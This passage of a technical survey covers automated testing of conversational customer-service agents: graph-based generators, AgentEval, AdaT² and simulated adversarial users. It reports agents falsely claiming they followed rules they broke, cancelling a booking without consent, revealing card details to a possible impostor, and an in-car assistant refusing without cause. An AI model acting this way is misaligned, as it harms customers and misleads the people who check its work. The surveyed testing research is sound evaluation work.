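where the sum covers all the possible next nodes. If earlier paths have taken the cancellation branch three times and the refund branch never, the weights are 4 and 1, so the next path takes the refund branch with probability 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%. This spreads the tests over the nodes, but it doesn't seek out particular combinations of choices. It could therefore miss a fault like the one in the invented airline's flow, which appeared only when a customer gave a surname and then agreed to cancel.

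Cutting the dialogues into pieces makes the tests easy to run but also easier to pass, because each test gives the agent a correct conversation so far and the agent never has to recover from its own earlier mistake. Even so, Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the models Arcadinho and colleagues evaluated in 2024, passed 83.3% of the tests but completed only 10.4% of the conversations without failing a test. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because an automatic similarity score compared each reply with a single expected one, and Arcadinho and colleagues acknowledge that other replies could also be acceptable.

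The fixed response to noise can also be wrong. In the complete airline test, the customer asks about a refund and then asks, "Can I move it to Friday instead?" The agent should answer that question even though it falls outside a refund procedure. A generator given only the refund procedure could label the question as noise and write a test that requires the agent to dismiss it.

### Whether the graphs prevent invented content

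If a model writes a dialogue directly from a procedure, it can add a rule that the company never made or leave out a branch, and only a careful reader will notice. The graphs break the job into smaller steps, some of which a program can check. For example, the program discards a flow graph that has more than one starting point. The sampled path determines which branch the dialogue follows, so the model has less to make up.

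To test this, Arcadinho and colleagues had the model write 50 dialogues without graphs. Two annotators accepted 34 (68%) of these and 192 (88%) of the 217 dialogues made with graphs. This comparison favours the graphs, because the annotators had already removed bad graphs before the model wrote the 217 dialogues. Arcadinho and colleagues adjust for the 6 of 55 flow graphs removed, which lowers the 88% to 78%.

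They do not adjust for the conversation graphs. They write that annotators removed 7 of 33, but their table shows no such removals. If 7 were removed, the same adjustment lowers the figure further, to 62%, which is below the result without graphs. The 68% is also uncertain, because a sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The experiment doesn't establish that graphs reduce invented content when nobody reviews them. It better supports using them as an aid to review, since the annotators found dialogues written without graphs much slower to judge.

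Filtering also discards a lot of material. Arcadinho and colleagues began with 168 procedures, and only 18 of them have tests in the final set. That is acceptable for a benchmark, but it would leave a company without tests for most of its procedures. Without human filtering, the same process kept 63 procedures and produced 2,696 tests, which ranked the evaluated models in the same order as the filtered set. As with the faulty tasks in τ-bench, though, a correct ranking doesn't mean the individual tests are right.

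Several projects from 2026 keep the graph but rely less on the language model. *SAGE* (2026) turns a service procedure into a graph and uses a rule engine, not a model, to work out the expected result. *Beyond IVR* (2026) lists customer journeys level by level from the graph, and people review every journey before the software generates scenarios from it. Only 4 of the 10 graphs a model drafted for this project met its standard. For long manuals, *MANTRA* (2026) samples small connected regions of the graph and writes scenarios that involve only the rules in each region. Kahani and Bagherzadeh likewise use the model only to word each scenario, and a program then checks that the scenario fits the intended item.

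### Intent collapse

Suppose the airline's help site has forty pages about baggage and one about bereavement fares. If a model reads all of it and writes fifty test questions in one pass, most will probably be about baggage, and none may be about bereavement fares. *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* calls this intent collapse, where the tests cluster on the most prominent topic and leave most of the agent's capabilities untested. Asking the model for more questions may only produce more about baggage.

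The paper's remedy, a tool called Scenario Studio, generates tests in rounds. It first builds a map of everything the agent is supposed to handle. A tracker records which parts the tests have reached, and each new round concentrates on the parts they have missed. Other generators can write the tests within this loop, while Scenario Studio sets the topics.

Scenario Studio, the gap-tracking generator, matched 86.6% of a general support agent's 127 reference queries, while DeepEval's generator matched 15.7%. Scenario Studio's lead over direct prompting of GPT-5.2 was much smaller, at 14.9 percentage points with a comparable model, so a good model with a suitable prompt may avoid much of the clustering without a tracker.

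The second agent in the study had 106 reference queries and a narrower job, booking rides for business customers. The paper's abstract claims statistically significant gains only for the first agent. This would make sense if the benefit comes from spreading tests over many topics, because a narrower agent has fewer topics for the tests to miss.

The tool's developers produced these results and chose the agents, the competing tools and the settings. A tester can run a fairer comparison with little work. The tester would set aside a hundred questions from the agent's logs that neither tool has used, give both tools the same documents, and generate the same number of tests with each. Someone who doesn't know which tool generated each test would then count the matches.

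*GRADUS* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies. It keeps a ledger that pairs each policy with each of its possible outcomes, and includes the ledger in the prompts so that the model favours outcomes with few scenarios. For the airline, "refund rule, refund due" and "refund rule, no refund due" would be separate entries. The model can skip combinations that make no sense, which keeps impossible conversations out of the suite. The ledger records only the intended outcome of each scenario, so the tester still has to run the conversation to check whether that outcome occurs.

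### Reading the code for likely weaknesses

Komoravolu and Mrini (2025), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, start from guesses about where the agent will fail, whereas generators that follow a procedure or a map test what it is supposed to do. Their tool reads the agent's code and draws a graph of its states, tool calls and error handling, and a language model looks for gaps, such as a missing fallback or a retry that doesn't work. The developer also answers questions about the agent's purpose, one at a time, and the tool searches the web for papers and bug reports about similar systems. A reasoning model uses this information to propose a list of possible weaknesses, and the developer can correct the list.

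The tool then tests each weakness in a separate series of conversations. For each conversation, it creates a customer with a goal and a manner, such as vague or impatient, and plays that customer until it reaches the goal or runs out of turns. An LLM judge, a language model that reads the conversation, scores the agent from 1 to 10. The next conversation is harder if the agent did well and easier if it did badly.

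Difficulty also runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. After a conversation at difficulty $d$ with score $s$, the tool calculates a suggested new difficulty:

$$q(d, s) = d + 3\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-(s-5.5)/2}} - 1\right)$$

It limits the result to between 1 and 10. A score of 5.5 leaves the difficulty unchanged, and no single score can move it by more than 3 points. If the agent scores 8.5 in the first conversation, the second has a difficulty of 7.4. If it scores 3.5 in the second, the tool calculates a difficulty of 6.0 from that conversation. The tool then averages the difficulties calculated from all the conversations so far, weighting each by $e^{-|s-5.5|/3}$, where $s$ is the conversation's score. Scores near the middle count for more, on the reasoning that a conversation the agent handles perfectly or fails completely gives little information about where its limit lies. In this example,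 the third conversation has a difficulty of 6.6. By default, the series ends after three conversations.

Komoravolu and Mrini compared the tool with ten professional annotators on two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. A full run of the tool took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling. The annotators' complaints fell into 12 categories, and the tool tested 9 of them. It never tested tone, which five annotators criticised in the travel planner and three in the article writer.

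The paper's tables only partly support its abstract's claim that the tool found "more diverse and severe failures than expert annotators". For the travel planner, the tool tested five suspected weaknesses that no annotator had mentioned, but the planner scored above 8 out of 10 on four of them, so those guesses were mostly wrong. The tool did find one clear problem that the annotators had missed in the article writer, which scored 3.5 for handling contradictory requirements.

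To see what the code reading and the web search contributed, an ablation removed both. The reduced tool proposed fewer and more generic weaknesses, and its scores had a variance of 7.15 instead of 3.23 on the categories that the annotators had also raised. It scored the article writer's citations 1.7, while the full tool scored them 6.0. With three conversations per weakness, some of these differences could be due to chance. Because the ablation removed both sources of information together, it also can't show how much the code reading alone contributed. For the travel planner, only the reduced tool tested for invented prices and availability. The planner scored 5.0 on that test, so the full tool had overlooked a likely source of factual errors.

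In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Komoravolu and Mrini warn of circularity, because language models both write and judge the tests and may favour failures that models can detect over those that bother customers. They add that the method works less well on agents with unusual or poorly documented code and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

### Choosing a method

The choice of test generation method depends largely on the form of the agent's rules. According to Clerissi and colleagues, Botium works with Dialogflow, Rasa and Amazon Lex, while Charm and CTG work only with Dialogflow. If the rules are in prose, a graph suits a procedure with many branches, and a coverage tracker suits a help site with many topics. The Agent-Testing Agent needs readable code and a developer who will answer questions, and it is most useful when the tested agent's weaknesses are still unknown.

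| Method | Best use | Signs that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Botium, with or without Charm | Checking that a designed agent recognises requests | Many conversations end in the fallback; a test fails in the full suite but passes alone; the rewritten sentences sound like nobody's speech |
| CTG | Guarding an agent that already works against unintended changes | Tests fail overnight although nobody changed the agent; recorded replies contradict the current policy |
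| Graph built from a procedure | Reaching every branch of a written rule | Some procedures end up with no tests; an expected reply contains a condition that is not in the procedure |
| Coverage tracker | Spreading tests over many topics | The tracker reports few gaps, but many questions from the logs match no test |
| Agent-Testing Agent | Looking for unknown weaknesses before launch | The proposed weaknesses would fit any agent; almost every series ends with a high score |

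An airline could reasonably use several of these methods, such as a graph for its refund and cancellation rules, where a wrong action costs money, and a tracker for general questions. Whichever generator it uses, someone should compare a random sample of the tests with the source documents before running them. If three out of twenty expected replies are wrong, correcting the generator will save more time than investigating the failures one by one.

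## Discovering an agent's rules by talking to it and testing their limits

In black-box testing, the tester can only send the agent messages and read its replies. Testers may have to work this way because the supplier keeps the agent's prompt and code private, or because their company is still deciding whether to buy the agent. They can still discover many of the agent's rules, because agents state them in conversation, for example when explaining why a ticket is not refundable. They can then check whether the agent follows those rules when a customer does something unexpected.

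### Faults that take several turns to reach

An agent can do the most harm when it changes a record, and it usually reaches that point only after several messages. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets out the conditions for cancelling under a policy of this kind. The agent must first look up the booking, and may then cancel only if the ticket is in business class, the airline has cancelled the flight, the customer's insurance covers the reason, or the customer booked within the last 24 hours. A test that opens with "Yes, cancel it" reaches none of these checks, because the agent will ask which booking the customer means.

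*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much record-changing actions matter in τ-bench runs by three models. It compared the numbers of record-changing actions and lookups (actions that only retrieve information) in each run with those in a correct run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing record-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. An even chance of success would drop to about 4% with one extra or missing record-changing action, and to about 45% with one extra or missing lookup. Record-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

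The scoring explains part of this gap. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so a wrong cancellation nearly always fails the task, while an unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database. But an airline would also treat the wrong cancellation as the more serious mistake, because it loses a customer their flight.

A boundary separates requests that the agent must treat differently. For the invented airline, the 24-hour refund rule separates a basic fare bought 20 hours ago from one bought 30 hours ago. A boundary test makes a request that falls on one side and checks that the agent handles it correctly. Which side a request falls on can also depend on what has already happened in the conversation. For example, the word "yes" permits a cancellation only after the agent has stated the refund.

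### How AgentEval explores an agent

In July 2026, *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* introduced AgentEval, a tool that finds an agent's boundaries through conversation and then tests them. It can interact with the agent only by starting a fresh session or sending a message.

It normally begins with 12 exploratory sessions of up to six turns each. The first four follow a fixed plan. One is used to ask the agent what it can do and what information it needs, two to carry an ordinary request through to the end, and one to repeat an earlier request and check whether the agent responds consistently. Before each of the other eight, a language model reads the conversations so far and picks something they have not covered.

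A language model then labels every turn. It draws up a shared list of activities for the agent, so that "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label. It also labels what the customer did, such as giving a reference or agreeing to a proposal.

The software then builds the graph by simple counting. Each agent activity becomes a node. When one activity directly follows another in a conversation, the software draws an arrow between them and records what the customer did in between. The technique comes from process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its logs. A graph of a benchmark airline agent had 46 activities and 54 arrows.

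### A graph from two conversations

Suppose a tester has held two conversations with the invented airline's agent. In the first, Ruiz asks to cancel booking QX41. The agent asks for a surname, and Ruiz gives it. The agent says that the ticket is 20 hours old and the refund will be $240, then asks whether to go ahead. Ruiz agrees, and the agent reports that the flight is cancelled.

In the second, Okafor asks to cancel booking QX57. The agent asks for the name on the booking, and Okafor gives it. The agent says the ticket is 30 hours old, so no refund is due, and asks whether to cancel anyway. Okafor asks to move the flight to Friday instead, and the agent says nobody can change the date of a basic fare.

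These conversations produce a graph with four nodes and three arrows:

| From | Customer's action | To | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for surname | Gives the surname | State refund and ask for consent | 2 |
| State refund and ask for consent | Agrees | Report cancellation | 1 |
| State refund and ask for consent | Asks for another date | Refuse date change | 1 |

The node where the agent asks for consent is an obvious place for a boundary test. The tester gets there again by asking to cancel QX41 and giving the name Ruiz. In the earlier conversation, Ruiz then agreed to the cancellation. The test changes only that reply, so the customer instead asks, "Does the $240 go back to my card?" The agent passes if it leaves the booking alone and either answers or says that it doesn't know. It fails if it reports a cancellation, because the customer hasn't consented.

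AgentEval writes its boundary tests in a similar way. It works through the nodes a few at a time, using a language model to propose changes near each one. The customer might ask for something before giving the required details, give an ambiguous value, agree too early, or carry on after the business seems finished. During the test, another model plays the customer and adapts the wording to the agent's replies. An LLM judge then reads the conversation and marks it as pass, fail, or inconclusive if the run never reached the point being tested.

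The tool also writes functional tests, which repeat requests that succeeded during exploration. These tests record values from the agent's replies, such as prices, and fail if a later reply gives a different value. As with CTG's recordings, a wrong price given during exploration becomes the expected price.

### Counting boundaries and duplicates

AgentEval counts the different boundaries its tests cover, because nobody had the complete list of the agents' boundaries needed to calculate the share covered. An auditor, a language model with access to the agent's code, policy and database, first rejects invalid tests, such as those that mention a booking that doesn't exist. For each remaining boundary test, it writes a card listing the workflow, the rule the agent should enforce, the customer action that might lead the agent to break it, and the success criteria. Two cards describe the same boundary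 only if their workflows, rules and success criteria match and their customer actions are of the same kind.

Take three tests of the consent rule. In the first, the customer asks whether the money goes back to the card. In the second, the customer asks whether it goes back to the bank account. In the third, the customer says, "Forget it, then." The first two are duplicates, because both replace consent with a question about payment. The third counts separately, because withdrawing a request is a different kind of action. The auditor therefore counts two distinct boundaries, and the duplicate rate is

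$$1 - \frac{\text{distinct boundaries}}{\text{valid boundary tests}} = 1 - \frac{2}{3} \approx 33\%$$

This method counts each way of testing a rule as a separate "boundary", so one rule can have several. The developers acknowledge that the auditor may count two similar boundaries separately, because it merges cards only when they clearly match.

### What AgentEval covered

The developers tested AgentEval on four customer-service agents from τ³-bench and repeated every experiment five times. They listed 30 to 45 documented behaviours for each agent and measured recall, the share of those behaviours that the functional tests covered. AgentEval also wrote at most 50 boundary tests per agent. The table gives averages for recall and for the boundary tests. Its last two columns come from an ablation that weakened or removed the graph.

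| Agent | Recall of documented behaviours | Distinct boundaries | Duplicate rate | Distinct boundaries with the graph only as a summary | Distinct boundaries without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.95 | 46.0 | 0.07 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Retail | 0.95 | 42.6 | 0.10 | 35.6 | 36.2 |
| Telecom | 0.87 | 38.8 | 0.19 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| Banking | 0.72 | 42.4 | 0.05 | 37.4 | 39.0 |

A recall of 0.72 means the tests missed about 13 of the banking agent's 45 documented behaviours, despite 16 exploratory sessions of up to ten turns each. Its services are more varied, and exploration reveals only the behaviours that the questions happen to cover.

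Giving the model a summary of the graph, without telling it which node to test, raised the number of boundaries found for the airline agent but lowered it slightly for the other three. Assigning nodes as targets raised the number for every agent, by 2.0 to 7.0 compared with the summary. Compared with using no graph, the full method found 9.6 more boundaries for the airline agent but only 0.6 more for the telecom agent. The telecom figures varied between repetitions with standard deviations of 4.1 and 5.8, so a gain of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

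The developers also tried aiming each test at a randomly chosen turn of the exploratory conversations. These tests covered the fewest boundaries for every agent, between 28.0 and 36.2, but produced nearly as many runs with a manually confirmed fault as the full method (7.8 versus 8.6 per repetition across the four agents). The graph spreads tests more widely, but these figures don't establish that it finds more faults.

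Building the graph adds almost no time. Exploring an agent and then writing and running its boundary tests took less than two hours with or without the graph.

### Three faults it found

One boundary test had a customer ask the airline agent to cancel a business-class round trip for two, give a reason, and withdraw the request in the next message. The agent cancelled the $8,872 booking at once, without saying what it was about to do or asking for confirmation, so the customer had no chance to back out first.

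In another boundary test, a customer activating a replacement debit card answered the banking agent's identity check with the wrong last four digits, expiry date and security code. The agent replied with the correct ones, which an impostor could have repeated in the next message.

In a functional test, a customer wanted to exchange a $94.01 kettle for a version that cost $102.02. The retail agent gave the price difference as $7.01 instead of $8.01. It then charged $8.01 to the customer's gift card but reported that the customer had paid $7.01. A tester can catch the first mistake by comparing the two prices, but needs the payment record to catch the second.

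Not every reported failure was real, and the developers confirmed these by comparing the conversations and the agents' tool calls with the policy.

### From places in a graph to stated rules

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), a successor to AgentEval by most of the same team, identifies three weaknesses in AgentEval. The small airline graph illustrates the first. Ruiz's refundable ticket and Okafor's non-refundable one share a node because in both cases the agent stated the refund and asked for consent, and the 24-hour rule is missing from the graph. A model given this node as a target has to guess which rule to test and what the agent should do. The second weakness is that the graph's size limits the number of targets. The third is that AgentEval chooses all its targets before running any tests, so it cannot learn from the results.

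AdaT² replaces the nodes with statements. Each statement gives one condition and the behaviour expected when it holds. A language model extracts the statements from the agent's replies and keeps each reply as evidence. From Okafor's conversation, it might extract "If a customer bought a basic fare more than 24 hours ago, no refund is due." A second check removes any statement that its reply does not support.

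For a plain test, the model that writes the tests receives one statement and tests the case it describes. Here, a customer with a 30-hour-old ticket asks about a refund, and the agent should say that none is due.

For a transformed test, the model also receives an instruction to change something. Lin and colleagues prepared 91 such instructions, including omitting a required input, approving only part of a proposed change, and setting a number to zero. "Omit one required input" could produce a customer who asks for a refund without giving a surname, which tests a different rule. An instruction that changes the ticket's age could move the test to the other side of the same rule. The model would then take the expected answer from Ruiz's conversation, where the agent promised $240. "Set a number to zero" does not apply because the customer doesn't supply a number, so the model reports that it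 cannot write the test.

### Choosing 400 pairs out of 11,466

In one experiment, AdaT²'s 126 statements and the 91 instructions made 11,466 pairs. The tool could try at most 400 of them, about 3.5%, and chose each in two steps.

First, it picks the most novel statement, the one least like any that already have a transformed test. To compare statements, software converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the tests already cover two versions of the refund rule, a statement about changing dates will come before a third version.

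The tool then uses a rule called Bayes-UCB to pick the instruction. Bayes-UCB is a method for bandit problems, such as how a gambler with many slot machines and few coins should divide the coins between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. It gives each instruction an optimistic estimate of its success rate, based on the results so far. The estimate can be high because the instruction has usually worked or because there is too little evidence to rule it out.

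Suppose the tool starts with no information about any instruction. At the ninth attempt, it estimates each success rate at a value that the true rate has a 90% chance of falling below. The estimate is 0.97 for an instruction that worked three times out of three, 0.90 for one with no attempts yet, and 0.54 for one that failed twice. The tool makes its estimates more optimistic as the run goes on, so two early failures don't permanently exclude an instruction. At the 99th attempt, it uses a 99% chance, and the estimate for the instruction with two failures rises to 0.78.

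AdaT² makes two of these estimates for each instruction $k$ and combines them into a score:

$$\text{score}(k) = q(\theta_k) \times q(\mu_k) \times 0.5^{m_k}$$

$q(\theta_k)$ is the optimistic estimate of how often the instruction applies, $q(\mu_k)$ is the estimate of how well the resulting tests turn out, and $m_k$ is the number of earlier attempts with the instruction. Each attempt halves the instruction's score, which encourages variety.

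Lin and colleagues give a test 1 point if the agent passes, 0.5 if the result is inconclusive, and 0 if the agent fails. They reason that the agent follows its policy most of the time, so a failure often means that the test was wrong. The drawback is that an instruction loses points when it exposes a real fault. In their experiments, the transformed tests still found faults. A human expert confirmed an agent fault in 12 runs, 10 of which came from transformed tests.

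AdaT²'s selection method mainly reduces the number of attempts needed to write tests. For the airline agent, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts to write 50 transformed tests, while random selection needed about 75. A version that used AdaT²'s initial ranking of the instructions without learning during the run needed about 55, and it did slightly better than AdaT² for the retail agent. Most of the reduction therefore came from the initial ranking. A tester with a smaller budget may do nearly as well with a short list of instructions that usually apply.

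### How many of the tests were right

Lin and colleagues compared AdaT² with AgentEval on the same four agents. They rebuilt AgentEval's boundary-test generator, removed its limit of 50 tests, and gave it the same exploratory conversations. Their auditor checked whether the agent's policy, as written in its prompt, tool code or knowledge base, defined each test's expected behaviour.

| Agent | AdaT² tests whose expected behaviour the policy defines | The same for AgentEval | Boundaries covered by AdaT²'s plain tests | Boundaries added by transformed tests |
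|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 83.3% | 55.6% | 62 | 13 |
| Banking | 81.7% | 68.1% | 101 | 46 |
| Retail | 77.2% | 66.3% | 46 | 25 |
| Telecom | 62.7% | 47.7% | 58 | 18 |

These boundary counts can't be compared with the earlier ones for AgentEval because the new auditor counts only rules that the policy defines, and counts each rule once no matter how many ways the tests approach it. For example, the three tests of the consent rule would count as two boundaries under the old method but one under the new.

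AdaT² covered more boundaries partly because it wrote more than three times as many tests. For the airline agent, its 300 tests covered 75 boundaries, while AgentEval's 90 covered 71. In another comparison, a model received the exploratory conversations without any statements and was asked to write boundary tests. Its tests covered at least as many boundaries as an equal number of the plain tests. The statements seem to help more with knowing the correct answer than with testing more rules.

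The percentages also depend on the auditor. It agreed with a human expert on 85% of a sample of 60 airline tests, while two other models agreed on only about two-thirds. The comparison between the tools is more reliable than the percentages themselves because the same auditor judged both, but it uses only one set of tests per tool and agent. AdaT²'s tests also detected more of the faults that the researchers planted in two of the agents.

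Both tools also leave a more basic gap, because they tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of each agent's boundaries. AdaT² tested both sides of 13 of its 75 airline boundaries and 11 of its 147 banking boundaries. Testing only one side can miss an agent that refuses every refund. Testers can fill this gap by going through the list of statements and looking for a booking on the other side of each one.

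### What the chat window hides

An agent can make a mistake that its reply doesn't reveal. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran 16 agent systems in simulated businesses whose records the researchers could inspect. In one run, the agent gave an acceptable reply and used the right tools in the right order, but it processed a $15.50 checkout twice, leaving the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across all the systems, 650 runs passed the check on the agent's reply but failed the task as a whole, about a tenth of the runs in which the researchers checked the reply.

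Skipped checks are even harder to notice, because the result can be correct. *PolicyGuide* found that, in successful runs, an ordinary tool-using agent skipped a lookup required by the policy before 25.4% of its record-changing actions on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. In an airline run described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the agent received full marks although it never looked up the booking after cancelling it. If the cancellation had failed without an error message, the agent would still have reported success.

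Asking the agent whether it followed the rules does not help. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work under long written instructions, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. In many of these statements, the agent cited the sections it had violated. Asking for the record itself works better. For example, "How many loyalty points do I have now?" could have exposed the double checkout if the agent had looked up the answer. This works only for records that the agent will show a customer.

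A tester also cannot discover rules that never come up in conversation. If the airline's agent always cancelled without asking for consent, the graph would have no node for consent, and AdaT² would have no statement about it. Some rules come up only for customers in unusual situations. For example, the banking agent must not close a credit-card account while a replacement card is in the post, and a tester without such an account may never learn of that rule.

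Between 22.0% and 36.0% of AgentEval's tests expect something that follows from general knowledge rather than from the agent's policy, such as asking for a missing value. A tester needs this kind of general expectation to catch an agent that never asks before cancelling. Lin and colleagues count such tests as a weakness, and they caused four of AgentEval's eight false alarms in their comparison. It makes sense to keep these tests and ask the agent's owner whether each failure is a fault.

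The agent may also state a rule wrongly or apply it to the wrong case. AdaT² relies on the agent's replies being mostly right, so it can turn a false rule into an expected answer. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) records such a mistake by a DeepSeek-based airline agent. The agent treated an uninsured economy booking that was more than 24 hours old as still within the refund window. The customer agreed to cancel, believing a full refund was available, and the agent cancelled the booking. A test of the consent rule would pass because the customer did agree. The tester could catch the mistake only by knowing when the customer bought the ticket.

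Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. In an example from *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), an airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets customers upgrade to a better cabin. It does not specify whether customers who upgrade may then change their flights. GPT-5 and a Mistral model treated the upgrade as a way to make the change possible, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the ban as still in force. A tester who questioned these agents separately would infer opposite rules, and each agent could pass the tests written from its own replies.

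Extracted statements describe what an agent says its rules are, so someone who knows the real policy has to check them. Reading a list of 126 statements takes an afternoon.

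## Using simulated users who try to make the agent fail

AgentEval's boundary tests and the Agent-Testing Agent both use a language model to play the customer, because a fixed script can't adapt to an unexpected question. If the next line of a script for the invented airline is "Ruiz" but the agent asks "Is this about the outbound or the return flight?", the rest of the conversation no longer tests what the script's author intended. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes the same problem with replaying real customers' messages. A reply such as "that one" can become meaningless once the agent has asked a different question.

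A simulated user avoids this by reading the agent's latest reply before writing each message. For the airline test, its instructions would contain:

- a goal, which is to find out what cancelling QX41 would bring and then keep the flight;
- facts, such as the surname Ruiz and a one-way ticket bought 30 hours ago;
- a persona, which is a manner of behaving, such as impatient or new to flying;
- a turn limit.

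When the agent asks about the outbound or return flight, the simulated user can now reply that the ticket is one-way. In Luo and Gao's design, the simulated user makes one request at a time, adds no requests of its own, and answers a question only if its facts include the answer. Like a customer, it sees the agent's messages but not the agent's tool calls.

### Five strategies for an in-car assistant

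A simulated user can also steer the conversation towards likely failures. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) tested a car manufacturer's prototype this way, giving the simulated driver five strategies. The prototype plans routes, finds places and controls vehicle settings.

| Strategy | What the driver does | Failure it should provoke |
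|---|---|---|
| Switching topic and returning | Asks about something else, then goes back to the earlier request | The assistant forgets what the driver said |
| Ambiguity | Makes a request with more than one plausible meaning | The assistant guesses instead of asking |
| Stacked constraints | Adds conditions bit by bit | The assistant misses one |
| Unsafe request | Asks for something dangerous or distracting | The assistant goes along with it |
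| Crowded plan | Asks for three or more stops in a short time | The assistant produces a poor plan |

Each conversation proceeds as follows:

1. A language model splits a seed request, such as a route that avoids tolls, into targets that the assistant should achieve.
2. The simulated driver sends an opening message based on the seed and on a given place, date and time.
3. After each reply, an LLM judge labels any failures, and the program updates the targets.
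4. The program removes any strategy whose intended failure has just appeared.
5. The driver's next message uses one of the remaining strategies. To keep the driver from sounding repetitive, the program never allows two unsafe requests in a row.
6. The conversation ends after 8 or 10 turns. It can end once half the turns have passed if the assistant has achieved every target or the driver has dropped the rest.

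Here is an invented conversation of this kind. The seed is "Take me to the main station without toll roads, and find a pharmacy that's open late."

| Turn | Strategy | What happens | Failures | Strategies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | The driver asks for a toll-free route to the station and gets one that takes 24 minutes. | None | 5 |
| 2 | Switching topic | The driver asks for a pharmacy near the station that is open after eight. The assistant lists three restaurants that are open after eight. | Irrelevant answer | 5 |
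| 3 | Returning to the topic | The driver asks whether there is a quicker way to the station. The assistant chooses a 19-minute route through a toll tunnel. | Forgotten context; missed constraint | 3 |
| 4 | Unsafe request | The driver asks for a film on the dashboard screen while driving. The assistant declines. | None | 3 |
| 5 | Crowded plan | The driver wants to buy flowers, collect a parcel and charge the car before a 6:30 train. The assistant's plan reaches the station at 6:50. | Poor planning | 2 |
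| 6 | Ambiguity | The driver asks to call Anna. The phone lists two Annas, and the assistant asks which one. | None | 2 |

The driver asked for a pharmacy, so the restaurants in turn 2 are an irrelevant answer, even though they may well be open after eight. This failure removes none of the five strategies, because none is meant to provoke irrelevant answers. Turn 3 removes two, because suggesting the toll tunnel both ignores an earlier statement and breaks a constraint. If the driver had opened with "Is there a quicker way to the station?", the agent could have passed easily, because the toll tunnel would have been a good answer.

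Removing strategies keeps the driver from spending the whole conversation on one weakness, but it relies on the judge being accurate. If the judge labels a good reply as forgetful, the driver stops testing the assistant's memory before finding a real lapse.

### What the strategies found

Negi and colleagues ran the assistant with six language models. Each model had six four-hour runs with the strategies and six without them as a baseline. All runs used the same simulator, seed requests and judge. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The runs produced 8,550 conversations, 2,895 of them with the strategies.

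The share of failing conversations rose from 19.2% in the baseline to 82.7% with the strategies, and each conversation revealed 2.96 times as many types of failure. To decide whether a conversation failed, the software calculated a score:

$$C = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{d_1}{2} + \frac{d_2}{2} + \frac{d_3}{2} + \frac{d_4}{2} + T\right)$$

The four values of $d$ are the judge's marks, from 0 to 2, for following instructions, handling context, planning and safety. $T$ is the share of targets completed. A conversation failed if $C$ was below 0.75. An assistant that got 1 for two qualities, 2 for the other two, and completed two of three targets would score 0.73 and fail. But a conversation could pass despite a clear mistake. The judge found a missed constraint in 44.4% of baseline conversations, more than twice the share that failed.

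The strategies alone may not explain the whole rise. The strategy runs used polite and impatient drivers and allowed 8 or 10 turns, while the baseline used one neutral driver and always allowed 8. The baseline driver also received no feedback from the judge during the conversation. Longer conversations and impatient drivers could each have caused some of the extra failures, and separating these effects would require runs that change one thing at a time.

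For a tester with a fixed amount of machine time, the number of different failing conversations is the more useful result. After removing near-duplicates, Negi and colleagues counted 2,394 with the strategies and 1,084 without them (the baseline), or 2.21 times as many in the same number of hours. The strategies did not find more kinds of failure overall. When software grouped the failing conversations by similarity, the baseline reached 99.0% of the groups and the strategies 96.9%. But the groups overlapped heavily, so this is weak evidence that the baseline missed no kinds of failure.

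Two strategies, crowded plans and stacked constraints, each provoked their intended failure a little under half the time. Unsafe requests mostly led to unjustified refusals, which is also useful to know about a product that people use while driving.

The 82.7% is not an estimate of how often ordinary drivers would have a bad conversation. Poor planning appeared in 62.3% of the strategy conversations and 0.6% of the baseline ones, largely because the strategy was to ask for crowded plans. A driver who never makes such plans won't see that failure. The 19.2% may not match everyday driving either, because the study did not weight its requests by how often drivers make them.

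### Difficult personas and customers with a goal

Testers can also give the simulated user a difficult personality and let it improvise. In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) had a language model invent "challenging" personas from a short description of the agent. One is Ava, a sarcastic traveller who mixes jokes into requests and mockingly praises dull answers. Others are vague, contradict themselves or keep changing their minds.

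Mayr and colleagues used simulated users to test a tourist assistant for Cambridge and an assistant that helps people set goals. They counted breakdowns, which are replies that make it hard for the user to continue. When the simulated users had ordinary personas, an average of 6.8 in 10 conversations with the tourist assistant contained a breakdown. The average was 9.2 with challenging personas. For the goal-setting assistant, it rose from 3.8 with ordinary personas to 6.6 with challenging ones.

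Challenging users also talked for longer, which gave the agents more chances to fail. The tourist assistant broke down in roughly one of every four replies with both kinds of persona, but the goal-setting assistant's rate rose from 0.03 to 0.13 breakdowns per reply with challenging personas. These counts come from an automatic detector that misclassified about a third of the turns in an English test set, although Mayr and colleagues also confirmed relevant breakdowns by hand.

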